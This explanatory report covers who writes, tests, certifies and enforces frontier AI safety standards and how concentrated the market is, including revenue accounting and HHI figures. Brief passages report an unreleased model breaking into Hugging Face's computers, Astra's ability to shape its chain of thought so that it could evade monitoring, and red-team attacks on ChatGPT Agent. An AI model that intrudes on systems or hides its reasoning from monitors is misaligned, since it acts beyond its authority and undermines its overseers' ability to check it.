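# Concentration in frontier AI development and who can set AI safety standards

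## What are frontier developers, and what does it mean to set a safety standard?

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. In late 2026 the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all American. They build foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data. The developer or its customers can then adapt these models to many uses, from drafting contracts to finding faults in software. Stucke and Ezrachi's *Antitrust & AI supply chains* contrasts them with a bank's model that can only predict which borrowers will default.

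"Frontier" describes a developer's position, which it keeps only by training better models. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored almost the same on a capabilities index from the research group Epoch AI, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz.

Such models carry risks that most software does not. They can find weaknesses in computer networks and write the code to exploit them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, reports that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon. Governments, customers and developers therefore want rules on how to test, secure and release frontier models. So far the developers have written most of those rules, and they hold most of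 the information outsiders would need to check whether anyone follows them.

### How a frontier model comes about

Developers and data workers first collect text, images and audio, remove duplicates and filter out some harmful material. During pre-training, the model then processes billions or trillions of examples. Whenever it makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts its weights, which are the strengths of the connections inside it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

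Pre-training produces a base model that has broad knowledge but is not yet trained to behave well. In post-training, the developer refines the model by rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones, alternating between training and testing until the results meet its specification. The model learns to refuse dangerous requests at this stage, for example. The developer then combines the model with other components to make a usable system. GPT-5, for instance, is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and filters that can block harmful content. After release, the developer monitors how people use the system and updates it.

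A safety rule can apply at any of these stages, but one that takes effect only at release comes too late for some dangers. In the summer of 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Developers release models in two main ways. Most frontier developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests and receive answers. The developer can then monitor use, cut off an abuser or withdraw the model altogether. In an open-weight release, anyone can download the weights, run the model and modify it. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, and users can remove its safeguards more easily. A requirement to monitor customers is reasonable for an API but has little effect once the weights are public.

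Capabilities can also spread without anyone downloading a model. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, for far less than the stronger model cost. Distillation requires a stronger model to already exist, so it cannot by itself advance the frontier, but it helps other developers follow.

### The supply chain

Frontier developers depend on other companies, some of which are also their rivals. The OECD policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* divides the AI supply chain into five layers. Chip companies, above all Nvidia, design the processors. Cloud providers such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google run data centres and rent out the computing power (compute) needed to train and use models. Data comes from the public internet and from firms that own private collections. Developers use these inputs to build foundation models. Application companies then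 build products on those models, usually through an API.

Stucke and Ezrachi write that in a textbook competitive market, every layer of the AI supply chain would have many rivals and each company would work in only one layer. In practice, some layers have few rivals and some companies work in several layers. Google, for example, designs chips, rents out compute, trains its Gemini models and puts them into its own search engine. A developer without its own data centres may have to rent them from a company that sells a competing model.

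The chain matters for safety standards because each layer controls something the next one needs. A cloud provider can stop a training run by refusing to rent compute, even if no law regulates such runs.

### Voluntary, contractual and legal standards

A safety standard is a stated requirement for how a developer tests, secures, monitors or releases a model. The consequences of ignoring a standard vary.

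A voluntary standard is a promise that a developer can break, though doing so harms its reputation. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated a frontier safety framework, a document describing how they plan to manage risks as their models improve. Most such promises were voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to turn parts of them into law.

A contractual standard binds the parties to an agreement. A hospital group could refuse to sign with a developer that won't accept certain security tests, and could cancel or sue if the developer skips them. Developers also impose conditions on their users. Shortly before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced that it would first open the model's most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a limited group of testers.

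A legal standard applies to everyone the law covers, whether or not they agreed to it, and a public authority can punish a breach. Other dangerous industries have had both industry and legal standards for decades. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to operate), gives two examples. Carmakers have ISO 26262, an international standard for the safety of vehicle electronics, and operators of British offshore oil and gas installations have been legally required to produce safety cases since 1992. The paper finds that frontier AI lacks comparable standards.

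A company's safety standard can cover more risks when it is written to satisfy the law than when it is voluntary. OpenAI's voluntary *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts a harm as "severe" only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote to satisfy rules in California and the European Union, includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. It also covers harmful manipulation, such as covert campaigns to sway elections, whereas OpenAI had moved persuasion out of the *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory, so the wider coverage may not yet have much effect in practice.

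### Five powers

"Setting" a safety standard can mean any of five things, and much confusion about AI governance comes from failing to distinguish them.

Writing a safety standard means deciding what it requires, including where any threshold lies. Testing means examining a model or a company against the requirement. Certifying means declaring, in a form that others rely on, that the model or company meets it. Enforcing means imposing a penalty, such as a fine, a lost contract or a blocked release, on whoever does not meet it. Changing the standard means later tightening, loosening or abandoning the requirement.

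*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) makes a similar division when it grades countries on their capacity to set standards. It separately assesses whether a country has published AI standards, whether a certification or testing scheme exists, and whether the standards have been revised since 2024. The list does not include enforcement, so a country could do well on it even if every developer ignored its standards.

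Information security shows how different groups can write, check and enforce a standard. OpenAI holds a certificate under ISO 27001, a standard for managing information security. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) writes and revises the standard. Independent certification firms inspect the company and issue the certificate. Customers do much of the enforcement, since many will not buy from a supplier without one. OpenAI controls none of these steps. However, the certificate covers how the company protects its data and systems, so it is not evidence that a model will refuse to help with a cyberattack.

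### One release: GPT-6 Astra

The powers over the safety of the models themselves are much more concentrated. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, which is the top level in its *Preparedness Framework*.

OpenAI wrote the requirement, and its April 2025 text classifies a model as Critical if, with suitable tools, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real-world systems without human help. A model is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal body of company leaders, approves the reasoning behind such thresholds. A legislature or standards committee could have set this threshold instead, but neither had done so.

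OpenAI also did most of the testing, though outsiders took part. Gray Swan, a company that specialises in attacking AI systems, tried to slip malicious instructions past the model. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, examined whether humans could still supervise Astra by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, the Institute found that Astra followed instructions to constrain its written reasoning in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The Institute concluded that Astra has capabilities that could enable it to evade monitoring. But it had limited time, could not complete its tests of Astra working as an agent, and made no claim about whether monitoring works overall.

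The Institute tests by agreement. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes the company's arrangements with the Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, as voluntary. Such arrangements can still be productive. The American centre found two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and built an attack on them that worked about half the time. But under the *Preparedness Framework*, outside evaluation takes place if OpenAI decides that a release warrants it and the evaluation is "available and feasible".

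Nobody outside OpenAI certified Astra. The company itself rated the model Critical in cybersecurity, High (one level lower) in biology and chemistry, and below High in the ability to speed up AI research. Mowshowitz pointed out that when OpenAI assessed the next release, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, its own biological tests showed little change, while Sequitur Research, an outside tester, found large improvements. OpenAI again rated the model High in biology. Sequitur could test the model but had no say in its rating, whether or not its test was better.

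Enforcement was also largely internal. The Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. This process had some effect. In OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, the company disclosed that it had paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, kept its largest planned training run on hold and stopped many Astra workloads until they met new security rules. Its new monitoring used roughly a fifth as much computing power as the activity it monitored. OpenAI imposed these measures on itself and could decide when to end them. The April 2025 text required the company to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards, but OpenAI judged whether they were adequate. California and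 the European Union could punish breaches of their own laws, but the company's framework did not require any outsider's approval before release.

OpenAI can also change the standard. In April 2025 it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. On 7 August 2026 it concluded that Astra might be Critical. Eleven days later, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewriting was still in progress. OpenAI made smaller changes with the release. It replaced two of its three tests for the Critical level in biology with three new ones, and published the results of the old tests a final time. Choosing the tests affects where the threshold falls in practice, though there may be good technical reasons for these changes, since a test that no longer distinguishes between models is of little use.

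The framework allows OpenAI to lower its own safety requirements if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk and publicly acknowledge the change, and it must remain more protective than the other developer.

### Who else could hold these powers

OpenAI held most of the powers over Astra because nobody else had taken them up. The candidates are:

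- A single developer can write, test against, enforce and change rules for its own models.
- A group of developers can agree on common rules, and OpenAI plans to pursue these with its rivals "with or without government support".
- A cloud provider can make safety conditions part of the contract under which a developer rents compute.
- A formal standards body, such as the joint AI committee of ISO and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, can write and revise a standard but cannot compel anyone to follow it.
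- An external auditor can test and certify, if the developer opens its records and systems.
- A regulator can in principle hold all five powers, and can back them with fines or a ban where the law allows.
- A large buyer, such as a defence ministry or a bank, can refuse to purchase a model that lacks a certificate or fails a test.

A combination of institutions is more likely to set safety standards than any single one. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes how technical practice could become law if government AI institutes in several countries agree on the best steps for a given test and each country then writes those steps into its regulation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes private auditors with secure access to non-public information, so that the public need not rely on companies "grading their own homework" or on governments to supply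 all the expertise.

### Why the number of developers matters

Having few developers makes some of this easier. A government can bring them together, as the White House did when six companies signed its voluntary Accord in September 2026. It also helps inspectors, because good tests are expensive and go out of date quickly. The UK AI Security Institute spent five months building a simulated company network that it expected no model released in 2026 to break into. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all twelve attempts. Inspectors who have to replace tests that often can follow a handful of developers more closely than fifty.

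Because there are so few frontier developers, each has more influence when others try to write rules for it. Developers have commercial reasons to keep information private, so legislators may have to ask the companies being tested what a reasonable test looks like. The OECD warns that dominant firms active in several layers of the supply chain could have undue influence on regulation.

Rules can suit the leading developers by being too weak, for example by setting thresholds that a company's next model won't reach. Rules can also suit these developers by demanding things that a rich company already does and a newcomer cannot afford, such as keeping a large testing staff or going through months of outside review. Critics of the industry often make both complaints at once, but stricter requirements would address the first problem and could make the second worse.

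## How concentrated is frontier AI development?

Market concentration is the degree to which a few firms account for most of a market. Frontier AI can appear to have dozens of competitors or only two, depending on whether one counts companies or compares their models' capability, their revenue or the amount of text their models process. A regulator who wants to involve every developer of dangerous models needs to measure capability, while one who worries about lobbying may care more about revenue.

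### Counting developers

Counts of AI developers are highest when they include every company with a language model on sale. The OECD found 9 developers of models for tasks such as reasoning and coding in January 2024 and 47 in April 2026. Over the same period, the number of available language models rose from 22 to 453.

Most of these models are not the best buy for anyone. The OECD identifies those that are by drawing an "AI Economic Frontier". It scores each model on a weighted index of common benchmarks, using data from the testing company Artificial Analysis, and records its price per token (a word or part of a word). For each month, it then picks the cheapest model that reaches each level of quality. Suppose model A scores 90 and costs $10 per million tokens, model B scores 70 and costs $1, and model C scores 65 and costs $2. A and B are on the frontier, but C is not, because B is both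 better and cheaper.

The number of developers on this frontier rose from 2 to 8 in three years. These developers included both large technology companies and specialised newcomers, and they hold a place on the frontier for only a few months. Customers have gained from the competition. The OECD's quality-adjusted price index fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026. Customers' bills may still rise, since AI agents use far more tokens per task than chatbots.

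For safety purposes, a count of eight companies is probably too high. A company can reach the price-quality frontier with a cheap, middling model like B, which may be far too weak to break into a well-defended network. The method also covers only models on sale, so it would have missed the unreleased OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face.

Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, counted every company with a model on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives programmers access to hundreds of models through a single interface. The total rose from 43 to 85 during 2025, but 75 of the 85 released open-weight models. Only 10 kept their weights private, and that number had not grown since April.

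### Capability, compute and country

The field is much smaller at the top of the capability rankings. OpenAI and Anthropic are nearly level on Epoch AI's index. Google has also held first place, so Parekh's (2026) description of the frontier as a "two-horse race" in *AI*, a newsletter scoreboard, is too narrow. Demirer and colleagues tracked which model led on Artificial Analysis's index, which combines eight benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 each led for roughly a year. From about April 2024, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro each led briefly, before OpenAI's o1 jumped ahead. The lead then changed hands more often, and by smaller margins.

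Chinese developers are also competitive on some benchmarks. According to Quartz (2026), Moonshot AI said in July 2026 that its Kimi K3 model beat OpenAI's and Anthropic's flagship models on certain benchmarks. For safety, the size of the gap between developers matters more than their ranking, because a model slightly behind the leader may be just as able to help an attacker.

Training compute would be a better guide to who can build the next frontier model, but developers seldom publish it. Their spending commitments are a rough substitute. Anthropic has $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Parekh put OpenAI's compute commitments at $750 billion. These sums cover many years and pay for serving customers as well as training, but few companies could match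 them. The OECD reports that the five largest American technology firms together made $400 billion in capital investments in 2025.

Frontier AI development is even more concentrated by country. The OECD found that American and Chinese developers build the overwhelming majority of leading models. The US and Chinese governments therefore have direct authority over nearly all the leading companies, and most other countries have to set standards for models that foreign companies make.

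### Revenue, and how to count it

OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was $13.07 billion, according to Quartz. Anthropic's was $4.6 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*, which drew on Anthropic's IPO prospectus. Anthropic took the lead in the second quarter of 2026, with revenue of $11.6 billion against OpenAI's $6.7 billion. In the third quarter, Anthropic's revenue was about $17 billion and OpenAI's was $10 billion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*.

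These figures are not fully comparable because Anthropic and OpenAI account differently for sales through cloud providers, which keep some of what the customer pays. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) gives the example of a customer who buys $100 of AI services through a provider. Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and lists the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales, a share Semafor put at 20 cents on the dollar.

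Accounting rules permit both methods. A company can record the whole price if it is the "principal" in the sale, meaning roughly that it controls the relationship with the customer and is responsible for delivering the service. An "agent" records only the share of the price it keeps. Francine McKenna, an accounting professor, told Axios that two companies with the same business model can reach different conclusions about whether they are principals or agents.

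The difference caused confusion in autumn 2026. In September several news outlets put OpenAI's annualised revenue (recent sales projected over a full year) at $70 billion. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) gave the figure as $50 billion. The higher number came from information for investors, who had wanted to see OpenAI's sales counted the way Anthropic counts its own.

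It is less clear how much Anthropic's revenue would shrink if it used OpenAI's method. A person familiar with its finances told Axios that it would fall by about 6–10%, but the prospectus suggests that the reduction could be larger. Cloud partners brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. Anthropic's fees to sales partners, which include the cloud providers, rose by $2.7 billion from a year earlier. That increase alone equals about 17% of its $16.3 billion in half-year revenue, though some of the money may have gone to partners other than cloud providers.

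The table applies each method to the latest annualised figures. OpenAI's are from September and October, and Anthropic's is from the end of October.

| Method | Anthropic | OpenAI | Anthropic's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each company's own method | $81 billion | $50 billion | 62% |
| Full price for both | $81 billion | $70 billion | 54% |
| Partners' cuts removed for both | $67–76 billion | $50 billion | 57–60% |

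Anthropic leads in every row, by margins that range from $11 billion to $31 billion.

Other measures may favour OpenAI. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Is Public* reports that Vinod Khosla, one of OpenAI's earliest investors, argues that tokens are a better measure than revenue because OpenAI charges less for them and its share of tokens is growing. Khosla has a financial interest in the comparison, but a company can handle more usage than a competitor while earning less revenue.

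Counting users could give a different picture again. The fund manager Dan Niles points out that Anthropic focused on businesses from the start, whereas OpenAI focused on consumers, who are used to free internet services. OpenAI's position is not secure even among consumers. In India, the largest market for both companies, downloads of Claude rose more than 15-fold in a year while downloads of ChatGPT fell by 21%. But downloads measure new interest, and ChatGPT could still have more regular users than Claude.

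### The Herfindahl-Hirschman index

Competition authorities often summarise market shares with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which is the sum of the squares of all the companies' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and a market of very many tiny firms scores close to zero. In an invented market where four developers have shares of 40%, 35%, 15% and 10%, the index is:

40² + 35² + 15² + 10² = 1,600 + 1,225 + 225 + 100 = 3,150

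Squaring the shares gives large companies extra weight, so the top two account for 2,825 of the index's 3,150 points. About 3.2 equal-sized companies would produce the same index (10,000 ÷ 3,150).

The 2023 US merger guidelines treat a market with an index above 1,800 as highly concentrated, down from 2,500 in the 2010 guidelines. In such a market, the authorities presume that a merger harms competition if it raises the index by more than 100 points. A merger of the two smallest developers in the example would raise it by 300.

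The index for real developers depends largely on which companies one counts as part of the market. If the market contained only Anthropic and OpenAI, the revenues in the table would give an index of 5,000 to 5,300. The accounting dispute changes the size of Anthropic's lead but has little effect on this index, because two companies would still share the whole market.

The index is much lower if the market is defined much more broadly. In Excess Returns' *Full Transcript*, the analyst Azeem Azhar estimates that customers outside China spent $110 billion on generative AI in the year to June 2026. Anthropic's revenue in that period was about $19.7 billion, or 18% of the total, and OpenAI's was roughly $20 billion, judging from its reported quarterly revenue. Together, the two companies would add about 700 points to the index. If no other seller had more than 5% of the market, the index could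 not exceed about 1,000.

Azhar's total includes customers' payments to application companies such as Cursor, which itself buys from developers, so the total understates the developers' market shares. The index for foundation models alone is probably between 1,000 and 5,300. That range is too wide to tell whether the market is highly concentrated under the 2023 guidelines.

Du (2026) estimates in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* that the index for language-model services fell from 4,558 to 2,086 over three years, equivalent to going from about two equal-sized firms to about five. The market would still count as highly concentrated under the 2023 guidelines, though not under those of 2010.

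Customers with a particular task may have fewer real alternatives. Demirer and colleagues calculated the index for different uses on OpenRouter, based on tokens. Programming, health and marketing each scored between 3,000 and 5,000. Translation scored nearly 8,000, roughly the score of a market with two companies, one of which has an 89% share. The index for all uses together was much lower because different developers led in different fields.

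### Turnover among the leaders

The index also does not reflect changes in which company leads. If the developers with 40% and 35% of the invented market swapped places every month, the index would stay at 3,150. Judging whether the leaders are secure requires following individual companies over time.

Demirer and colleagues used daily records of the tokens that each model on OpenRouter processed during 2025. They also had data from Microsoft's Azure cloud service on how much each business customer used each model from July 2023 to June 2025.

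The most popular models on OpenRouter changed rapidly in 2025. The top ten in December handled about 60% of all tokens on the platform. The same ten had handled about 30% in September, and none of them had existed in February. Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the dominant models early in the year, had fallen to a negligible share.

The leading companies changed places too. Anthropic's share peaked at 50% early in the year, after it released Claude 3.5 and 3.7. Google then rose to just above 40% with Gemini 2.0 and 2.5. In late August, Elon Musk's xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, an inexpensive model for programming, and took enough business from both to lead for a time. The Chinese developer DeepSeek peaked at 20%.

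These shares do not describe the whole market, as the researchers warn. OpenRouter's customers are mostly young companies that build apps, and programming made up nearly half of recent use. OpenAI had a small share of use there for much of 2025, although it earned nearly three times as much revenue as Anthropic that year. Several of the researchers also worked for Microsoft or Amazon, which have an interest in showing that AI markets are competitive. However, the paper's data on turnover are detailed enough for others to check.

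Leadership can change without many customers switching developers. When Anthropic released a new model in its Sonnet family, most of the demand came from users of earlier Sonnet models. The releases of Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok Code Fast 1 did not immediately reduce use of other models. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don't Tell Us*, which reports on a workshop where the researchers presented their work, also concludes that a new model seldom draws its demand from another developer's users.

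In a fast-growing market, a developer can take the lead by winning most of the new business, even if its rivals keep their customers. If growth slows, customer loyalty could make market shares much more stable.

The Azure data show similar habits. The share of business customers using more than one model in a month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to about 50% in mid-2025, but most of these customers concentrated more than 90% of their usage on one model. Demirer and colleagues conclude that they were mainly experimenting. Still, a business that has tried a second model could presumably switch to it more easily if its main supplier raised prices.

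### Stable oligopoly or contested market?

Some of this evidence suggests a stable oligopoly, a market in which a few large companies have little to fear from newcomers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were all leading developers in 2024 and still are in late 2026. Developers that keep their weights private also face little pressure to cut a model's price after release. Weighted by use, the prices of their models changed in 0.9% of weekly observations, compared with 10.5% for open-weight models. Open-weight models cost about 90% less for the same benchmark score, yet they handled only a quarter of OpenRouter's tokens in December 2025. Many customers evidently value things benchmarks do not measure, such as reliability, support or a familiar name.

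A market with few leading firms can still be contestable, meaning that rivals can displace those firms. Anthropic overtook OpenAI in revenue within months, and by autumn OpenAI was responding with new models and what The Straits Times describes as aggressive price cuts. Stable prices for individual models hide some of the competition, because developers often sell a better model at its predecessor's price. The OECD describes the market as highly oligopolistic but finds that a continuous flow of better models puts strong pressure on the leading firms.

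The evidence suggests that frontier AI development is a contest within a small group of companies, more than a settled oligopoly or an open market. Models lose their lead within months, but the group of companies building the leading models changes much more slowly. xAI's rise shows that a newcomer can join that group, at least in one part of the market.

Slow change in the group of leading developers makes safety standards easier to negotiate, because a government can expect to deal with most of the same developers from one year to the next. Competition among them makes agreement harder. When a lead lasts only a few months, a developer that delays a release by three months for a safety test could lose first place, so each has good reason to resist any requirement that its rivals do not also have to meet.

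## What keeps new companies from reaching the frontier?

The group of leading developers changes slowly because newcomers face high barriers to entry. The largest is the money a developer must spend before it has anything to sell. Other barriers are lower than they look, and matching last year's best model is much easier than matching this year's.

### Economies of scale and scope

A model costs the same to develop whether a thousand people use it or a billion. Suppose a model costs $2 billion to develop and $1 per million tokens to run, and customers want a billion units of a million tokens each. If a single developer serves everyone, development adds $2 to the running cost of each unit, so the average cost is $3.

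Now suppose four developers each build such a model and win a quarter of the customers. Each spreads $2 billion over only 250 million units, which adds $8 per unit and brings the average cost to $9. A newcomer with 5% of the market has an average cost of $41.

Economists call this fall in average cost economies of scale. Foundation models also have economies of scope, because the same model can check code and plan a holiday. One company can therefore serve both groups of customers more cheaply than two companies that each train their own model.

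### Compute and capital

The cost of developing frontier models has risen quickly. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) cites an estimate of more than $100 million for training GPT-4. Epoch AI estimated that the compute for Google's Gemini Ultra, also from 2023, cost $130 million. It found that training costs for frontier models had grown two- to threefold a year, and expected the largest models to cost more than $1 billion by 2027. If costs grew at that rate from GPT-4's $100 million in 2023, they would reach between $800 million and $2.7 billion in 2026.

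Such estimates usually cover only the final training run. Developers also pay for many trial runs and for the computers that serve their customers. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic's spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

A newcomer has to raise much of this money before it has customers. In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion, which would have paid for about two months of Anthropic's compute in the third quarter of 2026. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) reports that OpenAI also insisted that investors in that round not back its rivals. Several of the companies rich enough to invest on this scale also sell chips or cloud services to AI developers.

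Researchers have found "scaling laws", patterns that predict how much a model will improve with more training compute. These make raising money easier because an investor can judge in advance roughly what a larger training run will achieve, though not whether customers will pay for it.

A company can have enough money and still be unable to buy the chips it needs. Chinese developers face American restrictions on advanced chips and rely partly on domestic ones. According to Epoch AI, Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre.

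### Data and staff

Training data is harder for new companies to get than it was for earlier developers. Publishers have closed off much of the text that anyone could once collect from the public internet. Korinek and Vipra cite a survey in which 79% of American news sites blocked OpenAI's programs for collecting web pages. A developer that copied those pages earlier may still have them, while a newcomer has to negotiate a licence or do without. Some competitors also have data from their own platforms. Google can train on YouTube videos, and Elon Musk's xAI has trained on posts from his social network, X.

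Developers can replace some training data with synthetic data, which other models generate. Generating it takes compute, so a company with enough money can partly make up for a lack of data.

Experienced researchers are scarce because it takes years to learn how to build a frontier model. They also prefer to work where there is plenty of compute and other strong researchers, so a newcomer must pay them extra to leave a leading developer. The shortage may last, since universities have lost many of the people who would train the next generation. The share of new AI PhDs who went into industry rose from 21% in 2004 to 73% in 2022.

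A shortage of experienced staff is a serious barrier for an outsider with money and no experience. It is a much smaller barrier for a team that leaves an established developer together, because the team takes its knowledge with it. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and the company now earns more than OpenAI.

### Users and reputation

A developer with many users can use their conversations to train a better model, which may attract more users. Search engines and social networks grew dominant partly through such feedback. Korinek and Vipra consider it weaker for foundation models, since conversations with users are not the main source of improvement. They also cite the economist Joshua Gans, who showed that feedback can favour the company that is behind if each extra piece of data is worth much less than the one before. Anthropic overtook OpenAI in revenue despite OpenAI's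 early lead in users.

Users' habits are probably a greater obstacle for new companies than a lack of user data. Many customers stay with their main supplier even when open-weight models are far cheaper, so a new developer may have to offer a large discount or a clearly better model before cautious customers will consider switching.

### AI that speeds up its owner's research

In future, the most important barrier could be the advantage that developers gain from using their own models. A developer with better internal models than its rivals can write code and run experiments faster, so it may build the next model sooner and use that one to extend its lead. Korinek and Vipra call this an intelligence feedback loop and warn that it could let one developer dominate the market unless further progress becomes too difficult.

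AI previously produced more than a quarter of new code at Google. As of late 2026, it writes most of the code at the leading developers. Rivals cannot offset this advantage by becoming customers, because they cannot rent a model that its owner has not released.

So far no developer has pulled away. Globaia, a website that draws on Epoch AI's data, counts 12 times since GPT-4 that the top capability score passed from one developer to another. OpenAI also rated GPT-6 Astra below High for its ability to speed up AI research. AI may be speeding up research at all the leading developers at about the same rate, which would widen their lead over everyone else without changing the order among them. Newcomers also have to catch up with a frontier that is advancing quickly. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first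 models trained to reason at length. Models without such training improved by 6 points a year.

### A natural monopoly?

A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than several. The invented market above is an example, because one developer could serve it for $3 a unit, while four would need at least $9 a unit.

In September 2023 Vipra and Korinek argued that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, because models are expensive to train but cheap to use, and a single model can perform many tasks. The first companies to enter had also secured chips, data and staff, and had begun to keep their methods secret. A single producer would avoid duplicate training costs but would gain great power over its customers. Vipra and Korinek expected one or a few producers at the frontier and intense competition behind it, where compute is cheaper and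 skilled staff are easier to find.

OpenAI's GPT-4 was once well ahead of every other model, but by November 2024, 16 developers had passed the original version. The top four developers had almost equal scores on a public leaderboard where users compare two models' answers to the same request. OpenAI's top model had only a 57.7% chance of beating the top model from the fourth-placed developer.

Korinek and Vipra therefore revised their account to describe a market close to Bertrand competition, in which sellers of nearly identical products keep undercutting one another until the price barely covers the cost of producing one more unit. Suppose two developers in the invented market both charge $5. Either could win every customer by charging $4.90, so the other must respond. The price keeps falling until it is near the running cost of $1, because each developer has already spent its $2 billion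 on development and earns something from any sale above the running cost. At $1, neither recovers any of that $2 billion.

Fierce competition and a tendency to concentrate can exist together because companies accept losses in the hope of being among the survivors, who can raise prices once the others have left. Korinek and Vipra point out that many digital platforms in the early 2000s went through years of rapid entry and heavy losses until only one or a few dominant companies remained. Some AI developers have already given up competing alone. In March 2024, Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of the start-up Inflection AI as part of a $650 million licensing deal. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google with Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra think the rising cost of training played an important part in all three deals.

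A market can support more developers if demand grows faster than the cost of development. The table compares the original hypothetical market with a later one in which developing a model costs four times as much and customers use ten times as many tokens.

| Developers, with equal shares | Average cost: $2 billion to develop, 1 billion units | Average cost: $8 billion to develop, 10 billion units |
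|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3.00 | $1.80 |
| 2 | $5.00 | $2.60 |
| 4 | $9.00 | $4.20 |

Having a single developer is still cheapest in the larger market, but four developers can now break even at a price that would have been too low for two in the smaller one.

Korinek and Vipra were unsure in 2024 whether costs or revenue would grow faster. Anthropic's revenue has grown faster than its compute spending, which grew fourfold a year. The company earned more than three times as much in the third quarter of 2026 alone as in all of 2025. OpenAI's revenue has roughly kept pace with its compute, and by the third quarter of 2026 the company was earning at about three times its 2025 rate.

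The prediction of a single winner has failed so far. In March 2026 Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 25 points of one another on the successor to the leaderboard that Korinek and Vipra had used, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. By their formula, a model rated 25 points higher has a 54% chance of winning a comparison. The more cautious prediction, that a few developers would be at the frontier with many others behind them, describes the 2026 market well.

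The 2024 account of prices is less accurate now, at least for Anthropic. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue exceeded its total spending on compute, for both training and serving customers, by several billion dollars, even after subtracting a generous estimate of its cloud partners' cut. Its prices must therefore be well above the cost of running its models, and it could not charge that much if customers saw rival models as interchangeable. A shake-out could still follow if revenue growth slowed while training costs kept rising.

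xAI is the clearest test of whether a newcomer can overcome all these barriers. Musk founded it in March 2023, and its Grok-2 model ranked third on the leaderboard within 17 months. Korinek and Vipra take this as evidence that the market is contestable for anyone willing to spend enough. Few people are as rich as Musk or already own a large social network, so the example says little about the chances of an ordinary start-up.

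### What lowers the barriers

Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of running a model to reach a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. The cost of answering a question from a PhD-level science test with 75% accuracy fell from about 30 cents in January 2025 to about 0.04 cents within 18 months. Training also becomes cheaper as engineers find more efficient methods, though not necessarily at the same rate.

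Newcomers can also learn from published research. Google's researchers described the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in a 2017 paper, and OpenAI built the first GPT models on it. Leading developers have since become more secretive. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size and design, citing competition and safety, and Google began holding back many of its methods until they were in a product. Secrecy slows newcomers, but they still benefit from knowing that a result is possible.

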